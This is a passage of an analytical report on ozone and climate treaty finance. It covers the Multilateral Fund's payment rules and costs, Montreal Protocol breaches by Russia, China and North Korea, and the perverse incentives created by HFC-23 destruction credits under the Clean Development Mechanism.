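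The Committee first sets a starting point, the total amount of a chemical for which a country can claim funding. It then subtracts the amount covered by each grant. If a country starts with 1,000 tonnes and receives money to eliminate 300, it can claim for only 700 more, even if its factories have expanded. Once the Committee has funded a plan for a complete phase-out, the country can claim nothing more. TEAP notes that the country may later ask to change its targets, but it will not receive more money.

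This limits the cost, as the second of the six conditions requires, though the limit for HFCs is not yet complete. The Committee has agreed to measure the starting point in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, but in 2025 it postponed setting the level until its last meeting of 2029. Until then, donors cannot know the full amount of HFCs they may have to pay to eliminate.

Each HFC plan must commit the country to cuts of at least 10 per cent without further requests for money. When the government asks for an instalment, it must report how it used the previous one and submit a work plan for the next. A plan to eliminate HFCs imported in ready-mixed foam ingredients must also include a ban on HFCs in that kind of foam by the time the last factory converts. The Fund pays for checks on countries' consumption figures, up to $30,000 for a small consumer.

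If a country exceeds its promised level, the Committee can cut its funding by a set amount for every excess kilogram. At $50 per kilogram, for example, a country that was 4 tonnes over would lose $200,000. In 2009, countries were preparing plans for HCFCs, the gases that many factories had adopted after CFCs. According to UNEP, the Committee set up working groups that year on penalty clauses and on tying instalments to completed work.

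These arrangements largely meet the fourth condition, that money should follow performance. The pressure weakens towards the end of a plan, when little money remains to withhold. For HCFCs, the Committee requires countries to leave 10 per cent of the money for refrigeration repair and maintenance until the final year. After that, compliance depends on trade restrictions and the country's own interest in protecting the ozone layer.

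The Committee also withdraws money from individual projects that do not succeed. It had funded Petra Engineering, a company in Jordan, to make large rooftop air conditioners that run on propane. In December 2024 it invited UNIDO to propose using the same equipment for propane chillers, at no extra cost to the Fund. At its next meeting, in May 2025, it asked UNIDO to return the remaining money by the end of July.

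### Spending and results to 2026

TEAP reports that by the end of 2025 the Committee had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, and that 87 per cent of the projects were complete. The Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) reports that the Committee approved another $111 million in July 2026. That brings the total to about $4.5 billion.

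Officials measure the results in ODP tonnes, which weight each chemical by how much ozone it destroys compared with the most common CFC. By May 2025 the projects had eliminated 498,605 ODP tonnes, 2 per cent more than planned, with about 293,000 from consumption and 205,000 from production. Dividing all the money approved by the combined total gives about $8,600 per tonne. But that total counts some gas twice, once when a factory stopped making it and again when another stopped using it. Counting consumption alone gives about $14,600 per tonne. The tonnage is annual, so a lasting conversion avoids the same amount every year.

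Costs vary a good deal between industries. Each figure below is the funding approved divided by the consumption eliminated, based on the Multilateral Fund's totals to mid-2025. The figures exclude national plans, which often cover several industries.

| Use | Approved, $ million | ODP tonnes eliminated | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosol sprays | 93 | 27,606 | 3,400 |
| Foam | 445 | 69,790 | 6,400 |
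| Refrigeration | 613 | 51,684 | 11,900 |
| Solvents | 109 | 7,320 | 14,900 |
| Fumigants | 136 | 8,451 | 16,100 |

Later cuts look more expensive per ODP tonne because HCFCs destroy much less ozone per kilogram than CFCs. A country must phase out many tonnes of HCFCs to eliminate one ODP tonne.

The projects also reduced global warming, since most of these chemicals are strong greenhouse gases. ICF International estimated that projects completed between 1993 and 2011 would prevent emissions equivalent to about 6,700 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over 15 years. Even if we attribute all the money approved by mid-2025 to that benefit and none to protecting the ozone layer, the cost is about 64 cents per tonne.

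Compliance was very high. ICF International found that every developing country that had reported its 2010 consumption had met that year's deadline for ending CFC use. The finding does not cover countries that had not yet reported. ICF International also warned that up to 30 countries might need further cuts to meet the 2015 deadline for methyl bromide, a fumigant.

On average, completed projects slightly exceeded their targets and cost slightly less per tonne than the Committee had expected. Governments that pay into the Fund or receive money from it welcomed the review in UNEP's *Decision XXIV/11*, which calls the Fund "efficient and effective". The reviewers were independent, but a panel of eight governments guided their work, and much of their evidence came from the Fund's own project records and interviews with governments and agencies. In 2025 the Committee adopted a policy that separates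 evaluation from routine monitoring and assigns evaluation to a more independent officer, according to the Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025).

### What would have happened without the Fund

Reviews of this kind can establish whether factories converted, but they are less useful for estimating how many would have done so anyway as substitutes became cheaper and easier to buy. The effect of cheaper substitutes was probably greatest for aerosol sprays, where the Fund paid least per tonne and other propellants had been on the market since the 1970s. China's refrigerator exporters also had their own commercial reason to convert. Some companies switched to HFCs with their own money, as the special provision for them in the Committee's rules shows.

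How much the Fund achieved therefore depends partly on how much earlier it made factories switch. In the illustrative factory, a grant of $412,800 ends the use of 40 tonnes a year. If the owner would otherwise have continued for another 15 years, the grant avoided 600 tonnes at 69 cents per kilogram. If falling prices would have persuaded the owner to switch after five years, it avoided 200 tonnes at $2.06 per kilogram. If the owner would have switched after one year, the cost was $10.32 per kilogram. ICF International's climate estimate counts 15 years of benefits, so it overstates the benefit wherever factories would have switched sooner.

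The grant formula partly corrects for this. When substitutes become cheaper, a factory's extra running costs fall, and so does the amount it can claim. But the Committee changes its ceilings only occasionally, and it cannot easily reject a company that planned to convert anyway, because the company has good reason not to disclose that plan.

Cheaper substitutes are a weaker explanation for the closure of chemical factories. As customers switched to alternatives, CFC producers had reason to cut their prices, which would have tempted the remaining users to keep buying. Closing plants removes that temptation, and the Fund has approved $520 million for it. Even with cheaper substitutes, governments would still have had to license imports, train customs officers and locate small workshops. The Fund probably deserves most of the credit for factory closures and for poorer countries meeting fixed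 deadlines, but less for exporters and aerosol makers giving up CFCs. The credit can't be divided precisely without knowing when each factory would have changed unaided.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics have complained since the early years that the Fund pays out money slowly. It carried over $55 million of its first budget, $240 million for 1991 to 1993, into the next period, although that figure may include contributions that had not yet arrived. Projects also ran late. ICF International found that they took an average of 31 months to complete instead of the planned 20. An 11-month delay at the illustrative factory would add about 37 tonnes of HFC use.

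The main reply is that much of the delay occurs after approval, while factories carry out the work, and that the Committee could not have shortened its own procedures much further. ICF International described access to the Fund's money as "relatively quick". Because of the grace period, a late project did not necessarily make a country miss its deadline, but it did lead to more damage to the ozone layer in the meantime.

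Donors worry more about inflated costs. A company that knows the ceiling has little reason to ask for less, and the agency helping it earns a fee. Projects came in slightly under budget, but that could reflect either careful management or padded plans. TEAP's estimate of the cost of phasing out HCFCs in 2027–2029 is better evidence. The estimate for the consumption side was $428 million when TEAP used the average cost of past projects for certain factories, and $549 million when it used the Committee's guideline values for the same factories. If companies had routinely claimed the maximum, the two figures would be much closer.

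The dispute has since moved from individual claims to the total budget. At talks in July 2026, the United States called TEAP's scenarios for the next budget "maximalist", and several donors asked TEAP to use countries' actual consumption instead of the higher levels the treaty allows, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026). China and other recipients replied that their technical and financial needs were growing.

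An island that uses only a few tonnes of refrigerant still needs an ozone office, import controls and trained technicians, but paying by the kilogram would leave it with almost nothing. The Committee therefore pays very small consumers fixed sums. For a 10 per cent cut in HFCs used in repair and maintenance, a country that uses less than 15 tonnes a year receives $135,000. If it uses 10 tonnes, it receives $135 for each kilogram it cuts, while larger consumers receive at most $5.10. ICF International calculated that countries with low consumption had received about 10 per cent of the Fund's money while accounting for about 3 per cent of developing countries' use.

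The Fund thus pays small countries generously per tonne, but $135,000 has to cover several years of work. At the July talks, TEAP confirmed that its estimates for these countries mainly covered fixed costs and training, leaving little for anything else. Cuba argued that the next budget should reflect small countries' heavier burden. Donors that care only about tonnes have little reason to agree, but they have an interest in preventing smuggling, and illegal chemicals are easy to ship through a country that cannot afford trained customs officers.

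## Treaty breaches in Russia, China and North Korea

The Fund can withhold an instalment from a country that misses its targets, but this only works if the country still expects money. Russia broke the CFC limits in 1996, when it was supposed to be paying into the Fund as an industrialized country, and the other parties arranged conditional aid for it. Factories in China released a banned CFC after the Fund had paid the country to stop making it, and scientists exposed the emissions. North Korea exceeded its HCFC limits and did not answer questions about why, and in 2025 the parties suspended its right to trade in HCFCs.

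### The non-compliance procedure

In 1992 governments agreed on a procedure for dealing with members that break the treaty. A case can begin when another government complains, the treaty's secretariat raises a concern, or a country reports itself (Jacob Werksman, *Compliance and Transition*, 1996). An Implementation Committee of ten governments examines the case and looks for an "amicable solution". It can only make recommendations, and the yearly Meeting of the Parties decides what to do.

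Governments also listed the measures they might take. They can help a country in breach with money, technology or training, issue a caution, or suspend some of its rights under the treaty, including rights to trade and to receive funding. Russia later argued that they had to try these measures in order, from mildest to harshest.

### Russia asks for more time

The Soviet Union joined the Montreal Protocol in 1988 as an industrialized country, with the same deadlines as the United States. Russia took on those obligations and accepted the London Amendment in January 1992, within a month of the Soviet Union's collapse. Later that year governments moved the deadline for phasing out CFCs up to 1 January 1996. Changes of this kind bind every party automatically, so the new deadline applied to Russia without ratification.

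Russia met its targets until 1995 mainly because its economy was shrinking. Its production of ozone-depleting chemicals fell from 118,000 tonnes in 1990 to about 12,000 in 1998, according to a World Bank project document. Few factories had changed how they worked, and the government expected to miss the 1996 deadline.

Russia first warned the other parties in October 1994. In May 1995 it made a joint statement with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine, which the Implementation Committee chose to treat as a self-report. Russia wanted up to five more years, financial help and no new limits on its exports. It argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the original treaty, and that the Soviet collapse excused it because the collapse was beyond its control. Werksman thinks Russia used these arguments to win sympathy, since it did not pursue them in detail and never threatened to leave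 the treaty.

Russia's complaint about fairness was stronger. By April 1996 it owed the Fund more than $54 million, and it told the other parties that it was "now poorer than many of those whom [it] is required to help". By some measures its income per person was below that of Brazil, which could receive money from the Fund. But Russia was lobbying at the time to join the OECD, a group of richer countries.

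The parties could have refused to help and waited. TEAP, the treaty's expert panel, recognized that doing nothing might end Russian use of the chemicals sooner, by driving the companies that depended on them out of business. It warned that this could eliminate thousands of jobs across the former Soviet bloc. It also expected Russia to be up to four years late without aid. The delay would affect other countries, because Russia was the main supplier to at least 20 countries in the region.

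### Limits on exports and conditions on aid

In December 1995 the parties combined export limits with an offer of aid. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* allowed Russia to keep exporting the chemicals to Belarus, Ukraine and other industrialized members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Russia had to make sure that those countries did not resell them. The parties also recommended international aid, on condition that Russia reported every year on its progress and trade. If a problem arose with its reports or conduct, payment would depend on settling it with the Implementation Committee.

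The export limits were vague because the parties permitted some sales without expressly forbidding others. Werksman notes that one could doubt whether they had imposed a ban at all. Developing countries that competed with Russia to sell CFCs had wanted a clearer and wider ban. In practice, Russia restricted its exports to developing countries and set up licences to stop resale. Smuggling was a reasonable worry, since the Worldwatch Institute, a research group, reported that illegal imports into the European Union from Russia and Estonia in 1994 equalled the amount the EU could legally make that year.

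Russia objected that the parties had resorted to trade restrictions before trying milder measures, and it demanded a vote. The other parties recorded its objection and adopted the decision "by consensus" anyway. Werksman considers this practice, which he calls "consensus minus one", potentially more important than the decision itself. If full consensus were required, a country could veto penalties against itself and would rarely face any.

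Russia could not draw on the Multilateral Fund, so its ozone funding came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a separate fund for environmental projects. The GEF gave ozone money only to countries that had accepted the London Amendment. If a country had entered the non-compliance procedure, the Implementation Committee and the Ozone Secretariat also had to endorse the funding. This rule gave the Committee influence over GEF funding, although it had no money of its own to offer.

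The GEF divided its aid into three instalments. It approved the first, of $8.6 million, on the understanding that Russia would present a phase-out plan to the other parties and explain what it would do about its debt to the Fund. It then held back further ozone projects because developing countries feared that former communist countries would use up the GEF's money without paying into the Fund. It approved the second instalment on condition that the Ozone Secretariat confirmed Russia had answered the Committee's questions satisfactorily.

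Russia still missed the deadline. It used 13,955 ODP tonnes of the chemicals in 1996, none of it for exempted uses, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26* (1998). In the Secretariat's *Decision VIII/25* (1996), the parties recorded the breach and kept the aid conditional. They also asked for much more detail about Russia's trade, including each chemical's type, buyers and suppliers. Russia supplied those details the following year, and some of its trading partners clarified them.

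Russia's CFC consumption fell from 20,990 ODP tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996. In 1998 the parties agreed to treat Russia like a member in good standing as long as it kept to its new schedule. They warned that they might otherwise act to cut off trade in CFCs and halons.

### Paying seven companies to close

The GEF's first projects helped factories that used CFCs, but did nothing about the companies that made them. According to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004), this was a mistake because users were reluctant to switch while struggling chemical companies went on selling cheap CFCs.

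In October 1998 the World Bank therefore set up a separate programme to pay the producers to close. Ten countries promised $19 million and the GEF made another $10 million available, according to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*. Most of the money was for seven companies with the capacity to make about 140,000 tonnes a year. They received payment only after inspectors confirmed that the plants had closed, and the World Bank was to monitor the sites for five more years, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*.

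Russia had promised to stop producing CFCs by 1 June 2000 but did not stop until 20 December. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17* (2001) records that Russia also missed its targets for 1999 and 2000. The producers had permanently closed their plants by mid-2001.

The closures cost about $26.2 million, of which the GEF paid $7.8 million. Whether this was cheap depends on whether one thinks the donors bought the plants' capacity or their actual output. The costs per tonne below divide the total by capacity and, separately, by output in each of the last three years.

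| Amount closed | ODP tonnes a year | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 140,000 | 190 |
| Output in 2000 | 28,975 | 900 |
| Output in 1999 | 18,778 | 1,400 |
| Output in 1998 | 14,196 | 1,850 |

The World Bank used capacity and output in 2000, which give the two lowest figures. Even using output in 1998, the price compares well with the roughly $2,500 per tonne that the Multilateral Fund has approved for closing chemical production elsewhere.

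But production doubled between the year of the agreement and the year of closure, which looks like a perverse incentive. The companies knew they would soon have to stop, so they had a reason to sell as much as possible beforehand. The extra production does not seem to have increased the bill, since donors had pledged $29 million in 1998 and the final cost was slightly lower, but it did damage the ozone layer. If output had stayed at its 1998 level for the next two years, the companies would have made about 19,400 fewer ODP tonnes, which is more than they made in all of 1998.

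The same increase is some evidence against the view that Russia's economic collapse would have closed the factories without any payment. The collapse had caused most of the fall in production by 1998, and donors cannot take credit for that. But the factories were recovering when they closed and had a great deal of unused capacity.

### Why conditional money worked in Russia

Russia wanted to remain in the treaty. If it left, it could lose customers in developing countries and the right to trade with members in products containing CFCs. It also depended on the goodwill of the countries that most wanted it to comply. In the participation condition, the loss from staying outside (t) was already substantial, so a modest payment (s) could be enough to meet the condition.

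The task also suited payment on completion. There were only seven companies, their plants were large and hard to hide, and an inspector could tell whether one had shut. The donors could agree on a fixed sum and hold it back until the work was done. The companies then used the money to develop other products they could make instead, including substitutes for CFCs.

The results were more mixed where companies received equipment first and had to change their behaviour afterwards. Altaivitaminy, which made medical sprays, installed GEF-funded equipment but said it would keep using ozone-depleting propellant for the time being. The World Bank thought it should recover at least part of the money. Most of the other conversions succeeded, and the Bank judged that few of the major users would have survived without them. The GEF spent $39.5 million on these projects and the companies added $24.2 million.

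The Russian government contributed no money directly, and its interest faded as the main work ended. Delays at the environment ministry from 2001 to 2003 left about $7.7 million of GEF money unspent. In 2004 the ministry still had no permanent staff responsible for ozone, and Russia was the last major industrialized country that had not ratified the later amendments. The payments had closed factories, which is hard to reverse, but they had not made the government willing to continue the work on its own.

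The GEF supported ozone projects in Russia, as it did in Hungary, Poland, Ukraine and other former communist countries, because their economies were in transition. Russia's breach didn't qualify it for this aid, but added conditions to the aid and limits on exports. One could still object that Russia was paid after breaking the rules, while countries such as Germany and Japan met the same deadline at their own expense. A government that can plead poverty convincingly does have less to fear from missing a deadline.

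### The CFC-11 emissions from China

China posed a different problem because it had officially complied. The Fund had agreed to pay it in instalments to close its CFC factories, and the deadline for developing countries to stop using CFCs passed in 2010. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that world emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had risen unexpectedly. Countries were reporting almost no production, so somebody was probably making it illegally.

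Scientists can estimate emissions without relying on governments' reports. Sunlight slowly destroys CFC-11 high in the atmosphere, at a rate scientists can calculate. Suppose the air contains 1,000 units of the gas and sunlight destroys 20 a year. If the total falls by only 12 in a year, the world must have released 8. If the fall later slows to 6 a year, emissions have risen to about 14.

Such estimates are uncertain. If sunlight destroys 22 units a year instead of 20, the emissions in the example are 10 and 16, not 8 and 14. The increase is still 6, so scientists can be more confident that emissions have risen than they can be about the exact level. They also have to allow for changes in air circulation and for CFC-11 leaking from old foam and refrigerators, which is legal and can continue for decades.

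A global estimate cannot show which country is responsible. In 2019 Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace a large share of the increase to eastern China. When the wind blows from a polluting area, a station downwind records a brief rise in the gas. Scientists can work out which areas probably released it by combining many such readings with computer models of the weather. Rigby and colleagues could not account for the entire increase this way, partly because air from much of the world rarely reaches a suitable station.

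Air measurements are also limited as evidence of a treaty breach, because they can point to a region but not to a particular factory, and they cannot show whether officials knew. They don't measure production directly, and new foam traps much of the CFC-11 used to make it, so the illegal producers had probably made more than the measurements could detect.

Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, gathered some of the missing evidence from Chinese foam companies that were using CFC-11. Chinese authorities stepped up inspections and enforcement, and scientists later found that emissions had fallen again. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) dates the unreported emissions to 2013–2019.

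Donors had paid China to end CFC production, but some of it came back. Although the Fund could check the factories China had declared and the figures it reported, an illegal plant would not appear in either. The end of legal production may have made an illegal plant more profitable, because foam makers who wanted CFC-11 could no longer buy it openly. Since the deadline for CFCs had passed, the Fund had few CFC payments left to withhold. It was still paying for China's HCFC phase-out, which in principle gave it some influence.

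The illegal production in China does not show that the money was wasted. Without the payments, China would have had less reason to close its legal factories, and if it had never agreed to the limits, it would have had no obligation to pursue illegal producers. To enforce the limits, other countries needed both the promise that the payments had secured and the air measurements showing that somebody was breaking it.

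But the discovery also depended partly on luck, because the stations in South Korea and Japan happened to be in the right place. Even so, the first published warning came about five years after the unreported emissions began. In some regions, a similar breach would still go unnoticed. In November 2025 the parties agreed to continue studying ten possible sites for new monitoring stations, with up to $100,000 for the work in 2026, a tiny sum beside the hundreds of millions that the Fund spends every three years. Even good measurements do not guarantee a quick answer, as delegates have found with a longer-running gap in reports of HFC-23, another industrial gas.

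### North Korea loses its trading rights

North Korea's breach was small, and the evidence came from its own reports. In 2019 it exceeded its limits on making and using HCFCs. The following year it submitted a plan to return to compliance by 2023, with annual limits set out in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6*. The table compares its commitments with the figures it later reported, in ODP tonnes.

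| Year | Use promised | Use reported | Production promised | Production reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 58.00 | 58.03 | 24.80 | 24.81 |
| 2023 | 33.20 | 57.76 | 0 | 24.77 |
| 2024 | 50.70 | 51.43 | 17.90 | 21.61 |

In 2021 North Korea exceeded its consumption target by about 0.05 per cent, which could have been a rounding error. In 2023 it used 74 per cent more than the limit it had promised, and it had not stopped production. The limits for 2024 were looser because the plan returned to the treaty's ordinary schedule, but North Korea exceeded them too.

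The Implementation Committee asked North Korea for an explanation and a new plan in five recommendations, but received neither. North Korea also failed to report its 2023 figures on time, and in 2024 the parties gave it until 31 March 2025 to supply and explain them. It eventually reported the figures without explaining them. By then, the parties had cautioned it at three of their yearly meetings.

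In November 2025 the parties to the Montreal Protocol suspended all trade in HCFCs with North Korea. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12*, the suspension will last until North Korea returns to compliance or the parties decide otherwise. North Korea had sent nobody to the meeting, and there was no real debate. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that one delegate called the suspension a "clear escalation away from collaborative 'feel good' approaches to hard sanctions".

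The Bulletin describes this as the first time the parties have suspended a member's trading rights, which is correct if one counts only explicit suspensions. The limits on Russian exports in 1995 came close, and Werksman thought their legal basis had to be the same power to suspend a country's rights. But in 1995 the parties left some of Russia's trade open and avoided stating exactly what they had banned, whereas they explicitly banned all trade with North Korea in the chemicals concerned.

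The parties had few other options. The Fund had previously supported North Korea's efforts, but UN sanctions over its nuclear weapons programme obstructed further help. This raises a question of fairness, since the London text lets a developing country cite a shortfall in aid as a reason for not complying. The parties mentioned no such plea in their decision, but complained about years of unanswered requests.

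The parties were more patient with other countries that broke their limits. At the same meeting, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines explained why it had used too much HFC and proposed to return to compliance by 2035. The parties thought this was slow, but they only asked for a revised plan and issued a caution. They also closed Libya's case because it had followed its own plan and was back within its HCFC limits.

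It is unclear how well the suspension will work. In 2024 North Korea produced 21.61 ODP tonnes of HCFCs and used 51.43, so it probably imported more than half of what it used. If other countries obey the ban and smugglers do not fill the gap, its consumption should fall sharply. But North Korea, like India and China in the 1980s, has its own factories, which weakens a trade ban. The ban also does not help it end its HCFC production, and may encourage it to produce more.

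### Money, exposure and exclusion

The three responses would have worked less well if the parties had swapped them. Cutting off all of Russia's trade in 1995 would have hurt the neighbours that relied on its supplies. TEAP warned that even a ban on Russian sales to other former Soviet countries could push them towards the black market, or lead another country, such as Tajikistan, to restart idle factories. Offering China more money to stop making CFC-11 would have meant paying twice for the same promise, and would have shown other countries that a secret factory could bring a second grant. Exposing North Korea would have added little, because it had already reported the excess itself.

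The outcome in each country depended on why it was in breach and whether its government could be persuaded to act. Russia's government was willing to cooperate but short of money, and the companies that had to close were easy to identify. China's government had a reputation to protect and could enforce the law once outsiders had shown that someone was breaking it. North Korea did not respond to questions, and sanctions made it difficult to offer anything in return for an answer.

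The possibility of harsher measures probably helped with Russia as well. The parties had already overridden its objection once, and in 1998 they told it that they might cut off its trade. But they have yet to test this threat by imposing a full suspension on a large producer whose customers would also suffer. Suspending North Korea's trade cost other countries very little, and its consumption in 2024 was less than half a per cent of Russia's in 1996, measured by harm to the ozone layer.

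## Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23

The Multilateral Fund pays factories an agreed share of their costs. From 2006, a scheme under the UN climate treaties instead paid some makers of the refrigerant HCFC-22 a market price for destroying the waste gas HFC-23. At that price, the waste could be worth more than the refrigerant. This created a perverse incentive, a payment that makes the harmful activity more profitable or more common.

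HFC-23 forms whenever a factory makes HCFC-22. The best plants produce about 1.4 tonnes of it for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, and the worst produce more than 4. It has few uses, so factories usually vent it unless they are paid or required to destroy it. Major producers in rich countries had already begun to destroy it voluntarily. Governments at the time used an estimate that a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century.

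Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, rich countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gases and developing countries did not. The Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let a project in a developing country earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that it kept out of the air. The buyer of the credit could then emit one more tonne at home. The trade therefore raised total emissions unless the cut was "additional", meaning it would not have happened without the credits.

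### What a tonne was worth

Factories could destroy HFC-23 for less than €1 per credit, while credit prices peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. The table also uses a price of €10, about what project owners were getting per credit at the start of that year.

| | One tonne of HFC-23 | A factory destroying 500 tonnes a year |
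|---|---|---|
| Credits earned | 11,700 | 5.85 million |
| Income at €10 a credit | €117,000 | €58.5 million |
| Income at €24 a credit | €280,800 | €140.4 million |
| Cost of destruction, at most | €11,700 | €5.85 million |

The real cost was probably well below the maximum. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) puts the cost of the equipment at about $13.6 million and its upkeep at $35,000 a year. Over seven years, ignoring interest, that comes to about $2 million a year, or 34 cents a credit for the factory in the table.

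The credits also made HCFC-22 more profitable to produce. At a waste rate of 3 per cent, making a tonne of HCFC-22 produced 30 kilograms of HFC-23, and destroying it earned €3,510 at €10 a credit. The refrigerant itself sold for about €1,600 a tonne.

In Marketplace's *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007), the researcher Michael Wara said that industrialized countries had spent billions of dollars on these credits, when fixing a factory cost only a couple of million. Later figures support him, even if the equipment cost several times more than he said. By July 2015 the CDM had issued 540 million credits, about a third of its total, to 19 HFC-23 projects. The World Bank bought almost 129 million of them for €775 million, or about €6 each, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2010). If that was the average price, buyers paid around €3.2 billion for all the credits.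 Equipment for all 19 projects would have cost about $260 million at the price Munnings and colleagues give.

China taxed its factories' income from the credits at 65 per cent. That left a factory €3.50 from a €10 credit, over three times the cost of destroying the gas, and every eligible plant joined. The tax revenue also gave the government a reason not to make destruction compulsory, because cuts required by law might no longer have qualified for credits.

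### Evidence that factories made more waste

The CDM's Executive Board, which approved projects and issued credits, recognized the danger and capped the credits each factory could earn. For most projects, the cap was based on the factory's highest recent output of HCFC-22 multiplied by its lowest recent waste rate, or by 3 per cent if that was lower. The board admitted only factories with at least three years of data from before the end of 2004, which kept out new ones.

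But owners learned about the scheme in 2003, while the Board was still counting their production, so they had time to increase output. Wara found signs that they did. Output at participating factories grew by about 50 per cent between 2002 and 2004, compared with the 33 per cent that analysts had predicted. This evidence is circumstantial, because demand for air conditioners was also rising. The waste rates are less suspicious. Munnings and colleagues report that the average fell from 3.2 per cent in 2002, before owners knew about the credits, to 2.83 per cent in 2012, which was still about twice the best plants' 1.4 per cent.

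Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, used a better test. He used monitoring data from the registered projects to compare periods when a factory could earn credits with periods when it could not, such as after it had reached its cap. The factories made significantly less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits for it, and the CDM's rules seemed to determine how much HCFC-22 they made. One Chinese factory cut its production sharply, or stopped altogether, once it could earn no more credits. Munnings and colleagues found that this factory and one in Mexico were the only two out of 12 whose monthly output fell below a quarter of its average after they reached the cap.

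Factory operators had argued that their plants lacked the technical capacity to match the best waste rates. Schneider's comparison weakens that argument, since a factory that produces less waste when nobody is paying for it is evidently able to do so. The World Bank also publicly defended the crediting method, and the Environmental Investigation Agency complained that the Bank had done so without mentioning its own purchases of credits.

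Russian factories sold credits under Joint Implementation, a related scheme for countries with their own Kyoto limits. In 2015 Schneider and Anja Kollmuss compared how much waste gas Russian plants generated before and after they could earn more by generating it. According to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, three large projects dropped safeguards from their documents in 2011 and then raised their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels. Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, reports that one plant's rate of generating sulphur hexafluoride, an even stronger greenhouse gas, rose from 2 per cent to 16.9 per cent.

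The plants destroyed this extra gas, so the damage to the climate came from the credits rather than from the gas itself. If a plant makes 10 unnecessary tonnes of HFC-23 and burns them, it can sell 117,000 credits, and the buyers can emit 117,000 more tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejected the findings, according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*. Kollmuss herself said that the researchers could not prove fraud, only show that production rose as soon as it earned credits. But the timing is hard to explain otherwise, and little prevented the plants from raising production to earn credits. Host governments issued 97 per cent of Joint Implementation credits without international oversight. After its industrial collapse, Russia could issue too many credits and still easily meet its own emissions limit.

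In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, a wider study of the scheme, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) judged that about three-quarters of the credits probably did not represent additional cuts. But quality varied enormously by country. Yeo reports that they rated 97 per cent of Germany's credits as sound, which suggests that supervision mattered as much as paying by the tonne.

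### Did the credits increase emissions overall?

The strict caps may have offset some of the cheating in the CDM. Suppose the Board lets a factory earn credits on up to 300 tonnes of HFC-23 a year. If the factory would have produced only 250 tonnes without the scheme, it gets credits for 50 tonnes too many. If it would later have grown to produce 400 tonnes, it destroys 100 tonnes without earning credits, which benefits the climate.

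Munnings and colleagues estimated the credits' net effect on world emissions for 11 factories in China and one in Mexico from 2006 to 2013. They had to assume how much HFC-23 the factories would have released without the CDM. In the version they consider closest to the real scheme, the credits raised emissions by the equivalent of about 118 million tonnes of carbon dioxide if growth was low, but reduced them by 503 million tonnes if it was high. Their middle assumption gives a net effect of almost exactly zero, which they think is the most likely result.

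That middle assumption came from one expert's view of how fast an individual factory might grow, and the range around it is too wide to settle the question. Still, the study is a good reason to doubt that the CDM's HFC-23 credits were mostly worthless. But Wara's complaint holds even if every credit represented a real cut, because the buyers could have had the same cuts for a small fraction of the money.

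Regulators acted before that study appeared. Carbon Market Watch, then called CDM Watch, had requested a review of the crediting method. It reports that a UN panel confirmed major loopholes and that the Board suspended the method in 2010 (Carbon Market Watch, 2011). A later version capped the waste rate eligible for credits at 1 per cent. At €10 a credit, this cut the most a factory could earn per tonne of HCFC-22 from €3,510 to €1,170, still far more than the cost of destroying the gas. New Zealand barred companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits from December 2012, and the European Union did the same after April 2013. Without those buyers, the factories had little reason to renew their projects.

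### After the payments ended

*Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) estimated world emissions from air measurements at five remote stations, including ones in Ireland, Barbados and Tasmania. By its estimates, emissions fell from 13,300 tonnes in 2006 to 9,600 in 2009, after the credits and voluntary action in rich countries had taken effect. They then rose to 14,500 tonnes in 2014, the year the last reported CDM destruction ended.

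Some factories seem to have kept their destruction equipment running without payment. If all the factories in developing countries had vented their HFC-23 in 2014, emissions should have been about 20,800 tonnes. India, however, allowed its producers to vent HFC-23 from the end of its CDM projects in 2013 until October 2016, when the government ordered them to burn it.

China reported cutting its HFC-23 emissions by 45 per cent in 2015, 93 per cent in 2016 and 98 per cent in 2017. Together with India's order, those cuts should have reduced world emissions by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017, to 2,400 tonnes. Air measurements showed that emissions in 2017 were 12,500 tonnes higher than that. In 2018 they reached 15,900 tonnes, the most on record. Stanley and colleagues calculate that the excess emissions from 2015 to 2017 were equivalent to 309 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly what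 Spain emits in a year.

They suggest that the reported cuts did not fully happen, that somebody was making HCFC-22 in secret and venting the waste, or both. Secret production would have to be very large. If HFC-23 waste is 3 per cent of HCFC-22 output, 12,500 tonnes of it implies over 400,000 tonnes of undeclared HCFC-22, more than two-fifths of the 947,000 tonnes that countries reported for 2017. Incomplete cuts therefore look like the more likely explanation for most of the gap.

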